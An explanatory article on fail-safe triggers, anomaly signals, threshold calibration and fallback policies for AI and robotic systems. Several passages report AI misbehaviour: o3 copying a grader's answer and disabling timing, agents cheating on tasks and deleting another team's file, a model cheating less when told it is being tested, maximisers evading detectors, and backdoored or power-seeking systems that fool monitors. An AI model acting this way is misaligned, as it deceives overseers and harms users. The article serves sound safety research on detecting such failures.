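# Fail-safe triggers and conservative fallback policies for AI systems

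## What is a fail-safe trigger, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A fail-safe trigger is a rule that stops an AI system's normal operation when the system appears to be in an unfamiliar situation, and hands control to a more cautious fallback policy. The fallback policy might halt the machine, run a slower routine that engineers trust, or ask a person what to do. A mechanical fail-safe, such as a train's air brakes engaging when air pressure is lost, guards against one hazard that its designers anticipated. Triggers for AI systems are harder to design, because a system that optimizes hard for an imperfect goal tends to do the most harm in situations its designers never considered.

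Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate the problem with a robot that cleans an office. Its designers notice that on ordinary days the robot's success rises in proportion to the bleach it uses, so they reward it for using bleach. Bleach consumption is now a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want. Suppose the robot has four options tonight (the numbers here are invented):

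| Option | Bleach used, in litres (proxy score) | Value to the office | Times in the last 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| Mop the kitchen and corridor | 2 | 2 | 300 |
| Mop the whole floor | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Pour the storeroom's bleach down the drain | 40 | −20 | 0 |

The proxy matches the designers' wishes exactly for all three kinds of mopping, and a thousand nights of records give no reason to doubt it. But a hard maximiser, a system that always takes the option with the highest expected proxy score however strange that option is, pours the bleach away. It makes no difference that this option is rare, because a maximiser chooses by score alone, and one bad option is enough if it scores highest. A quantilizer instead draws at random from the better-scoring part of ordinary behaviour, so it picks options roughly in proportion to how common they are.

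Getting a high proxy score in a way the designers did not intend is reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the idea in symbols. For a situation x and a response y, they write r\*(x, y) for the true objective and r̃(x, y) for the proxy, and define the proxy gap as

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

In the table, the gap is zero for every kind of mopping and −60 for the drain. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a system towards responses that raise r̃ and lower r\*. Wang and colleagues also explain why this tends to happen with responses that were scarce in the data behind the proxy. Early in training, a high proxy score usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards those scarce responses, where the proxy stops tracking what the designers care about. A trigger can use that scarcity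 as a warning sign, since the only option in the table with a large proxy gap is also the only one with a zero in the last column.

METR, an organisation that measures what advanced AI models can do, describes one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grading software calculated the correct answer in advance, for comparison. The code o3 wrote searched the computer's memory of running functions for the grader's answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the synchronisation step on which the timer depended, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. Misunderstanding does not explain this, because when METR asked o3 whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

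Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. It lists a rate of 8.0% of runs for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates on the same test of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent cheating can greatly distort capability estimates. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could finish half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

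A system can also encounter unfamiliar situations without searching for them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a system learned and the conditions in which it works; inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. Amodei and colleagues imagine the cleaning robot moving from a factory to an office, where it uses harsh factory cleaners on the furniture and tries to wash a pet with soap. This can happen even if the reward has no flaw. Their main worry is that the system may not notice the change. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, for example, do badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their mistakes. Shift and reward hacking differ in a way that matters for any safeguard. Shift causes errors wherever conditions happen to have changed, while a hard maximiser searches for errors and settles on those that increase its reward.

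### One step of the loop

The safeguard has four parts. The normal policy proposes what to do. An anomaly signal says, as a number, how unlike past or approved experience the situation or the proposal is. The trigger compares that number with a threshold, and the fallback policy acts if the trigger fires. One step looks like this:

```
s = observe()                    # the current situation
a = normal_policy(s)             # usually the best-scoring action
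u = anomaly_signal(s, a)         # higher means less familiar
if u > threshold:                # the trigger
    a = fallback_policy(s)       # halt, cautious routine, or ask
execute(a)
```

On the night the robot finds the storeroom open, its normal policy proposes the drain. If the anomaly signal is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the action appears in the records, the trigger can be set to fire when the signal exceeds 0.05. Mopping the whole floor appears 100 times, so it scores 1/101, or about 0.01, and would pass. The drain never appears, so it scores 1, and the trigger fires. The robot then parks itself and messages the caretaker. Researchers call the caretaker a mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that can choose actions when the system defers.

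The check has to come before `execute`, because afterward it could only help explain why the storeroom is empty. The signal also has to measure both the plan and the situation, or it will miss cases where only one of them is odd. On the night of the drain only the plan is odd, while with a dog asleep under a desk only the situation is.

The same arithmetic shows a drawback of the rule. If the company opens a new meeting room, mopping it has n = 0 and the trigger fires. If the fallback is simply to halt, n stays at zero and the robot never mops that room. Somebody has to do the job, or approve it, often enough for n to rise. Amodei and colleagues also point out that halting can itself do damage, for example when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

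### Why designers look for novelty

A simpler safeguard would be a list of forbidden outcomes. Lists work when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that overrides its learned policy with a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it flies too near the ground. They doubt that the method extends to a system running a power grid, which can fail in too many ways to list. Penalties have the same weakness. A designer can subtract points for knocking over a vase, but would also need a penalty for everything else in the room that could break.

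A monitor may be able to recognise novelty without a list of possible failures. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that learn by copying demonstrations, which needs only recordings of the task going well. Half of the recordings are used to build a detector that scores how far a new observation departs from normal, and the other half are used to set the threshold, so neither step requires anyone to name a failure.

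The argument needs novelty and harm to coincide often enough. Many novel things are harmless, which is why the same monitor has a further stage that filters out benign anomalies such as a changed background. That stage brings back some of the judgement about harm that the novelty test had allowed the designers to skip. Harm can also look routine. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and deleting files is normal for such an agent. Flattery and padding, which Wang and colleagues list among the most common ways language models exploit a proxy, are not unusual either. So a novelty trigger is probably best suited to extreme cases, where a system has found something far outside its record, and poorly suited to everyday corner-cutting.

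### The 2016 and 2021 proposals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains most of the pieces of the four-part loop, though it does not propose the loop itself. One piece is the trip wire. Designers plant and monitor a plausible weakness that the agent could exploit but should not, and stop the agent immediately if it does. Amodei and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere.

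*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with flawed scoring, doing an unusual amount of its work outside the function that the benchmark measured. The research took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, and the change in rate doesn't establish why the model behaved differently. Still, the results suggest that a trip wire that looks like a test may fail to catch misbehaviour.

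Another of the 2016 proposals was to cap the reward, so that extreme and improbable strategies are no longer worth pursuing. With a cap of 4 in the bleach example, pouring bleach down the drain would score the same as mopping the whole floor, so a maximiser would have no reason to prefer mopping. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and closes its eyes. The robot collects a normal reward, so a cap does not prevent the strategy.

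The closest precursor to the modern trigger is in the discussion of distribution shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). The paper calls for a system that performs well on new inputs most of the time, knows when it is performing badly, and then acts conservatively or asks for human input. But it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. Control theory already offered methods for deploying conservative policies under uncertainty, but the paper reported no known work combining them with a detector of out-of-distribution failures.

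*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explicitly links anomaly detection to fail-safe policies. The concern is partly malicious users, who have an incentive to try new methods because familiar kinds of misuse are easier to spot. A detector that notices such an anomaly "can trigger a fail-safe policy" and flag the case for a human. The paper also suggests monitoring the agent itself. If the agent is gaming a proxy such as human approval, detecting unexpected activity could help people decide when to stop it or step in. These were research directions, and detectors were weak at the time. The paper notes that detectors for large images still could not reliably identify random noise as anomalous.

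### External and built-in triggers

Engineers have since built the combination that was missing in 2016, and they have done it in two rather different ways.

An external trigger is a separate detector added to a policy that has no information about it. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) added a visual anomaly detector, trained on normal runs, to robot arms with learned policies. When the detector fires, the arm pauses, then adjusts its position slightly, then resets to a state from which a learned model predicts success. In trials of reaching for a door handle and placing an object, the addition raised the success rate under disturbances that included deliberate interference by people.

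A built-in trigger draws on the agent's own uncertainty. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses one in a learned controller for an electricity network. The uncertainty signal comes from an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose outputs tend to differ where they had little training data. When uncertainty is high, a conventional optimiser takes over. Engineers still have to set the threshold by hand for each ensemble, because raw uncertainty scores are not comparable between ensembles. A pessimistic agent goes further by building caution into its decisions, choosing actions as if a bad but still credible hypothesis about the world were true.

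An external detector can guard a policy whose workings nobody understands, which is an advantage with neural networks. But nothing in the policy's goal discourages it from evading the detector. If stopping lowers the proxy score, a hard maximiser that can predict the detector will choose the highest-scoring plan that doesn't set it off. A built-in trigger leaves no separate detector to evade, but it works only if the agent is uncertain when it should be. The overconfident speech recognisers show that a learned system can be confident when it is wrong.

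### Misses and false alarms

Either design can fail to fire when something is wrong (a miss) or fire when nothing is (a false alarm). For a given anomaly signal, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better signal.

METR's search for reward hacking produced both false alarms and misses. On one set of tasks, its staff flagged runs with abnormally high scores and read them by hand. They also had a language model check the runs for cheating. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs a person should review. In a comparison on runs by an older Claude model, the two methods together found five real hacks, of which the high-score rule caught three and the language model four. Both may have missed others. A high score is also a poor signal for failed attempts to cheat,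 and many of o3's attempts failed.

In the electricity study, the engineers could choose how many misses to tolerate. With the tolerance set at 20%, the system used its fallback 61.5% of the time, and switching to it removed 88.0% of the gap in constraint cost, which measures how far the network strayed outside its operating limits. A fallback that runs more than half the time has to be able to do the system's normal work, not just stop it in an emergency.

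When the fallback is a person, too many alerts also cause alarm fatigue. An operator who has dismissed forty harmless alerts is likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it is real. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors that catch nearly everything and rarely raise false alarms.

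## What can serve as the warning signal, and how is it turned into a decision to stop?

The signal in the bleach example was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times an action appears in the records. Counting works when a system chooses from a short list of actions. It fails for camera images or written answers, which almost never recur exactly, so n would almost always be zero and the trigger would fire almost every time. For these, the signal has to measure how similar a new case is to past ones. Engineers usually do this by measuring distance from past data, estimating probability density, comparing the predictions of several models, or checking one model's predictions against what happened.

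### Distance from past data

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, before it produces an output. Engineers can store the vectors from normal operation and score a new input by how far its vector lies from them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, describes three common versions of this score: the distance to the average of the stored vectors, the average distance to the few nearest ones, and the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

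The first version usually takes the form of the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the shape of the data:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here μ is the average of the normal data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose the cleaning robot logs two numbers each night, the bleach it used and the floor area it cleaned, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. On normal nights the two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For a night with values (a, b), the formula becomes

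D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19.

A busy night at (1.5, 1.5) gives D² = 0.45/0.19 ≈ 2.4. A night at (1.5, −1.5), with a lot of bleach and very little clean floor, gives D² = 8.55/0.19 = 45.

| Night | Straight-line distance from average | Mahalanobis distance | Share of normal nights at least this far out, if the data follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 31% |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 2.1 | 6.7 | about 2 in 10 billion |

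Neither number is unusual by itself, since about one night in eight lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average on any one measure. Both nights would therefore pass separate limits on bleach and floor area. Only the combination shows that the second night is unusual, and it is what one would expect from a robot that pours some of its bleach down the drain. The calculation also takes little computation. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which tests failure detectors for robots controlled by vision-and-language models, recommends the Mahalanobis distance as a default because it needs no extra training and is much simpler to implement than the alternatives.

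A distance between features can reflect only what those features contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these methods test whether an input produces atypical features rather than whether the input is new. If a network has learned only to tell carpet from tile, a tiled floor with a dog asleep on it may produce the same features as an empty one, and then no distance computed from those features will distinguish the two.

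A warning can also be missed when it lies in a direction in which normal data hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations in such directions, which is why the second night scored 6.7. But with many features and limited data, Σ is hard to invert reliably, so engineers often add a constant to every variance. This correction, called shrinkage, weakens the magnification. Adding 0.5 in the bleach example reduces the second night's distance from 6.7 to 2.7. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for nearest-neighbour distances and argues that shrinkage makes the Mahalanobis distance fail for the same geometric reason.

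The score can even rate corrupted inputs as more normal than intact ones. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on deliberately corrupted recordings of brain activity. The Mahalanobis distance did better than comparable methods when the researchers shuffled the channels, but consistently worse than guessing when they applied a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. That means the filtered recordings tended to lie closer to the centre of the normal data than intact recordings did.

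### Probability density

A density signal starts from a generative model, a network that learns the probability distribution of the normal data. For a new input x, the model returns a density p(x), and the signal is −log p(x), which rises as x becomes less likely. This signal failed badly on a simple test. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher density to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images, so a trigger built on them would fire on the animals and vehicles before it fired on the house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the new data are simpler than the training data.

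Part of the explanation is that the most likely point need not be a typical one, as *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) points out. In a 1,000-dimensional bell curve with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 away from the centre, because there is so little volume near it.

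A better model would not remove the difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density values depend on how the data are represented. For example, a warehouse robot might handle cubic boxes with sides spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. If the robot records the side s, every size has a density of 1. If it records the volume, the density becomes 1/(3s²), which is 33 for a 10-centimetre box and 0.33 for a 1-metre box. A rule that flags densities below 1 would pass every box if the robot records side length, but flag every box wider than about 58 centimetres if it records volume. Using density as an alarm therefore assumes that the chosen representation is the right one, and engineers seldom state that assumption.

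### Disagreement within an ensemble

*WAIC, but Why?* proposes training several density models and combining their densities with a measure of how much the models disagree. This did better than existing methods on most of the standard tests, though the paper has no full explanation for why.

Disagreement between separately trained models can also serve as a warning signal, without using densities. The electricity network's controller uses this signal, and its models tend to disagree where data were scarce.

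An ensemble can fail to give a warning when all its models make the same mistake. In the robot's thousand nights of records, the value of a night's work always equals the litres of bleach used. Five models trained on those records could all learn that rule and predict a value of 40 for emptying the storeroom down the drain. Their spread would be close to zero on the one option that needs a warning. Real ensembles have related problems. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) cites earlier evidence that such uncertainty estimates get noticeably worse when the data shift, and reports the same result from its own tests on corrupted photographs.

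### Prediction error of a world-model

A learned world-model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the gap between that prediction and the actual sensor readings can serve as the warning signal. This signal can catch changes that no single image would reveal. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish changes in what an agent observes, such as nightfall, from changes in how the world responds, such as a loss of tyre grip. On black ice, a car's camera images may look ordinary, but the world-model predicts that braking will slow the car, and the prediction error rises sharply when the car doesn't slow.

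Prediction error can be measured only after an action, such as a car braking, so it can't stop that action. This makes it better suited to dangers that build up over several steps than to a single irreversible act. The error also rises wherever the world is hard to predict, such as a corridor full of people, even if nothing is wrong.

Reconstruction error, which measures how well a model can rebuild an image after compressing it, can be a weak warning signal when the model is very capable. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) tested it with Cosmos, a model trained for that task. Cosmos rebuilt even a video of a failure so well that little signal remained. In the same study, the Mahalanobis distance flagged every unfamiliar case but was prone to overfitting to the data used to set its threshold.

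### Setting the threshold

A distance of 6.7 does not by itself mean stop. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and a method called conformal calibration lets engineers choose one with a known limit on false alarms. It works as follows:

1. Run the system 99 times under normal conditions and record the highest value that the signal reaches in each run.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
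3. In use, stop the system if the signal exceeds that threshold.

The proof works by ranking the highest value from a new normal run together with those from the 99 old ones. If the new run is the same kind as the others, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. In general, for n calibration runs and a false-alarm limit δ, the threshold is the value ranked (n + 1)(1 − δ) from the bottom, with the rank rounded up. With ten runs, the lowest limit the method can support is 1/11, or about 9%.

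Engineers use the highest value in each run because if they calibrated on single moments, a 5% chance of a false alarm at every moment would eventually stop most long runs. The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and an unusually calm set of 99 runs would produce a threshold that is too low.

The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the signal, so it puts no limit on misses. If the signal were a random number drawn afresh for each run, the procedure would still stop only 5% of normal runs, but it would also stop only 5% of disasters. To limit misses in the same way, engineers would need a representative sample of disasters, and they used a novelty signal because no such sample exists.

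The limit on false alarms also depends on new normal runs resembling the old ones. Fail-safe triggers are meant for times when conditions change, and some changes are harmless. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied robots facing clutter, new lighting and reworded instructions, and point out that thresholds calibrated on the original conditions can become unreliable. They added deliberately altered runs to the detector's training and calibration data. With one policy on a real robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But a rule that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73 there, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Altered calibration runs also help only with the kinds of change they include.

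### Signals that build up over time

A brief jump in the warning signal, such as when a person walks past the camera, often doesn't mean the robot will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector based on the idea that real failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertainty about what the robot should do, occurring together and lasting for some time.

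FIPER uses two small networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network is accurate on similar observations and inaccurate on others, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the warning signal. Both networks take as input the features that the robot's policy computes, so the signal reflects how unfamiliar an observation is in the policy's representation.

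The second signal measures uncertainty about actions. The policies in the study can generate many different plans for the same observation, so FIPER samples a batch of them and computes their entropy, a measure of how widely the plans scatter. Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because variance can be large even when every plan is sound. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may go left in half its plans and right in the other half. Entropy stays low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and rises when they are widely spread.

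FIPER adds up each signal over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. The window is a compromise between judging each step separately, which flagged most of the successful runs, and adding up scores from the start of a run, which caught failures late. The delay was largely because failed runs last longer and so accumulate higher totals.

Römer and colleagues tested the detector on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and no examples of failure. They also tried an alternative rule that fires when either signal is high:

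| Rule | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Both signals high | Simpler time-varying threshold | 91% | 65% |
| Either signal high | Conformal band | 98% | 18% |
| Either signal high | Simpler time-varying threshold | 100% | 5% |

Requiring both signals makes the detector far more usable but causes some misses. The limit on false alarms still holds, because the combined alarm can fire only when both separate alarms do. If either signal were enough to trigger the alarm, the two false-alarm rates could add up.

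The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. It covers the conformal band but not the simpler threshold, which gave the best overall results. The band stopped 16% of successful runs, a figure Römer and colleagues averaged over settings with guaranteed limits between 1% and 10%. The tests deliberately included changed objects and starting positions, which the guarantee does not cover, and the same runs were used for training and calibration, although the proof requires separate ones. A system trying to avoid the alarm would also need to keep only one of the two signals low.

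### Signals aimed at reward hacking

The robots in these studies fail by accident. A system that hacks its reward may be confident and competent throughout, so researchers have looked for signs of the hacking itself. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for agents that learn by trial and error in games and simulated control tasks. One learns which actions normally follow which, then computes the perplexity of each new sequence, a measure of how unexpected its actions are. It flags sequences whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the average. Another looks for anomalies in the rewards, such as sudden jumps. Two more compare the proxy with the true objective, which the researchers could measure in their test environments. Designers can rarely do this outside a test, and if they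 could measure the true objective easily, they would have little need for a proxy.

For language models, the most developed signal of this kind comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025). Developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from human choices between pairs of them. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and it picks up accidental patterns in those choices, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

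Miao and colleagues' version, InfoRM, forces each answer through a narrow internal representation of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the representation S for carrying information about which answer people preferred, Y, and penalises it for carrying anything else about the text X:

maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β controls how strongly the model compresses. If length doesn't predict what people like, the representation should lose most of the information about it.

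To detect hacking, Miao and colleagues first collect answers from the chatbot as it was before training on the reward model. They compute the average and covariance of those answers in the compressed space, then measure each new answer's Mahalanobis distance from that average. If the original answers follow a bell curve, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an original answer would lie at least that far out. They flag a new answer when this probability is below 0.01. When each answer is compressed to 128 numbers, the cut-off is a distance of about 13, compared with about 11 for a typical original answer. The share of flagged answers tracks how severe the hacking is. It stays low early in training and rises sharply later, so developers can use it to decide when to stop.

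Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was badly repetitive, needlessly refused a question or wandered off the topic. The hacked answers stood out from the rest in every model and dataset. The choice of distance and the compression both mattered. Hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under straight-line distance, and outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking in the internal space of a standard reward model without this compression.

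The evidence for detection consists of plots. The paper's numerical tables measure other things, mainly how good the resulting chatbots were. On a test set of requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the answers of chatbots trained with InfoRM to those of chatbots trained with a standard reward model in 41% to 76% of comparisons, depending on the language model, and preferred the standard version in 9% to 20%. These results show that InfoRM is a better reward model, but not that it is a reliable alarm. The hacks were also crude enough that a reader would spot them at once. The threshold depends on the bell-curve assumption, and Miao and colleagues make that assumption fit better by discarding the most extreme of the original answers. Conformal calibration would avoid the assumption.

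### Did the output arise for the usual reasons?

Some hacks produce output that looks right. When o3 copied the grader's answer, for example, its program returned the correct result but obtained it the wrong way. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, is an attempt to detect such differences in how an output is produced.

The standard illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, with a camera to show whether the diamond is still there. In every training case, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is in the vault. Then the system lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera an old picture. The image looks the same as before, so a warning signal based on the image stays low, but the process inside the system that led to the image has changed. The original plan was to find an explanation of why the camera shows the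 diamond in the training cases, and to raise an alarm whenever that explanation no longer accounts for what the system is computing.

Nobody can yet write down such explanations for a large model, so experimenters use simpler substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Alice and Bob questions. For one model, the best detector worked almost as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, which resemble the vault case because the output is fine and only the reason for it differs.

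But no detector worked across all tasks and both models. Part of the earlier success in this kind of test was also an artefact. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 32, so that the test questions used names absent from the detectors' training data, detection became harder on nearly every task. The earlier detectors had probably responded to the name rather than the reasoning.

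*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the model's error on a set of trusted examples and on the new case. If the same mechanism produces the output in both cases, the errors should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the new output. The method doesn't measure internal activity, which an attacker can disguise. It needs access to the weights and a small trusted set, but not the training data.

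Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted by an attacker and activated by a particular trigger in the input. It beat earlier methods on image models and also worked on language models that had been altered to hide their backdoors from activity-based detectors. Their theory of why it might work is that a backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to rely mostly on weights that normal performance doesn't depend on, so random changes to the weights affect the two separately. This reasoning applies less well to a system that deceives using its ordinary skills. Researchers use backdoors because they have no reliable way to obtain models that deceive of their own accord.

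Researchers who worked on the original proposal at the Alignment Research Center report obstacles that better measurement would not remove. For example, suppose a burglar uses a tool that nobody has seen before, and the system honestly protects the diamond with an equally new defence. The diamond is still there, but not quite for the usual reason, so a strict detector would raise a false alarm.

One proposal for distinguishing honest protection of the diamond from camera tampering is to ask what the cameras would show if the system had carried out only some of its actions. Partial protection may lose the diamond, but then every camera shows an empty vault, whereas partial tampering can leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing it gone. The test gives the wrong answer if the burglar attacks the cameras, because an honest system that defends only half of them will also leave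 conflicting pictures.

A looser definition of "the usual reasons" would reduce false alarms, but it creates the worse problem of missing real threats. Suppose a system behaved well in training only because that helped it to gain power later. When it lets the thief in to gain power, it has the same reason it had for guarding the diamond, so there would be no alarm.

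## What should the system do once the trigger fires?

A trigger only decides when normal operation stops. What happens next depends on the fallback policy, and designers have six main options:

| Fallback | What the cleaning robot would do | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Park where it stands | A state in which standing still does no harm |
| Quit the task | Give up tonight's cleaning and report why | Work that nobody minds finding half done |
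| Follow a cautious routine | Mop only the kitchen, slowly | A routine that doesn't rely on whatever has failed |
| Hand over to a person | Message the caretaker and wait | Somebody free to answer in time |
| Stop a training run | Discard today's update and keep yesterday's software | A saved version that behaved well |
| Optimise less hard | Pick one of the better ordinary cleaning plans | A trustworthy record of ordinary plans |

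### Stopping is not automatically safe

Halting does little harm when nothing depends on the next action. Stopping a chatbot mid-sentence annoys its user, and stopping a training run wastes some computing time. But for a machine that moves, stopping is also an action, and its effects depend on where the machine is.

A fallback can cause harm if the system chooses it based on a wrong description of what happened. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator that November, the software had wrongly classed the crash as a side collision, so it tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying still. Pulling over is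 usually a sensible fallback because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard.

Handing over to a person avoids fixed rules like this one, but someone has to be available. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests for confirmation had spiked. The resulting backlog left some cars waiting a long time for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and said it would change them.

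Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten employees each answer one request a minute, and the fleet normally sends two requests a minute, so nobody waits. If a blackout raises the rate to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait half an hour. A company that staffs for the average rate of requests will have too few people whenever one event sets off many triggers at once, and unfamiliar conditions tend to affect a whole fleet together. Researchers have also designed agents that need to ask their mentor less and less often, in some cases with proofs that the agents avoid catastrophe while they learn.

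### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

Both robotaxi companies had a fallback, but they had no assurance that it would be safe or available when the car needed it. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) propose to get that assurance by restricting what the system does before anything goes wrong.

Their example is a delivery drone that uses a camera and a neural network to find its way around a city. If the network fails, the drone can still measure its speed and tilt but not its position. Landing, the obvious fallback, could be dangerous because the drone might be over a busy road.

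Sinha and colleagues therefore start from a recovery set. This is a set of safe states that the system can stay in without the part that has failed. In symbols, let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows from state x, action u and a disturbance w such as a gust of wind. Let g(x) be what the remaining reliable sensors report, and let π be a simple recovery policy that uses only those sensors. Then R is a recovery set if

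f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in R, for every x in R and every disturbance w within known limits.

A drone on a field with its motors off meets this condition, and so does an aircraft that has braked to a standstill on a runway. A drone hovering without a working camera doesn't, because the wind can push it into a building.

The controller's job is then to make sure that a recovery set is always reachable. It uses model predictive control, a standard method in which a machine plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and plans again. At each step it does the following:

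1. It computes a normal plan towards the goal, and a fallback plan that uses only the reliable sensors.
2. It checks that the fallback plan ends in a recovery set for every disturbance and every position error within the assumed limits.
3. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and takes that action.
4. If the monitor fires at the next step, it carries out the rest of the fallback plan it has already saved, then switches to the recovery policy.

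The third step matters most because it keeps the fallback available. The two plans share their first action, so the drone can always take that action and still complete the fallback plan. If the controller can't find a pair of plans that passes the checks, that also counts as a trigger.

In simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe ground on either side. It flew towards the road, slowed down while its only reachable landing place was behind it, and crossed once it had found a fallback path to the far side. Another drone flew normally, looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, and came down on the road. Keeping a safe fallback available therefore has a downside even when the trigger never fires, which in this case was a slower flight.

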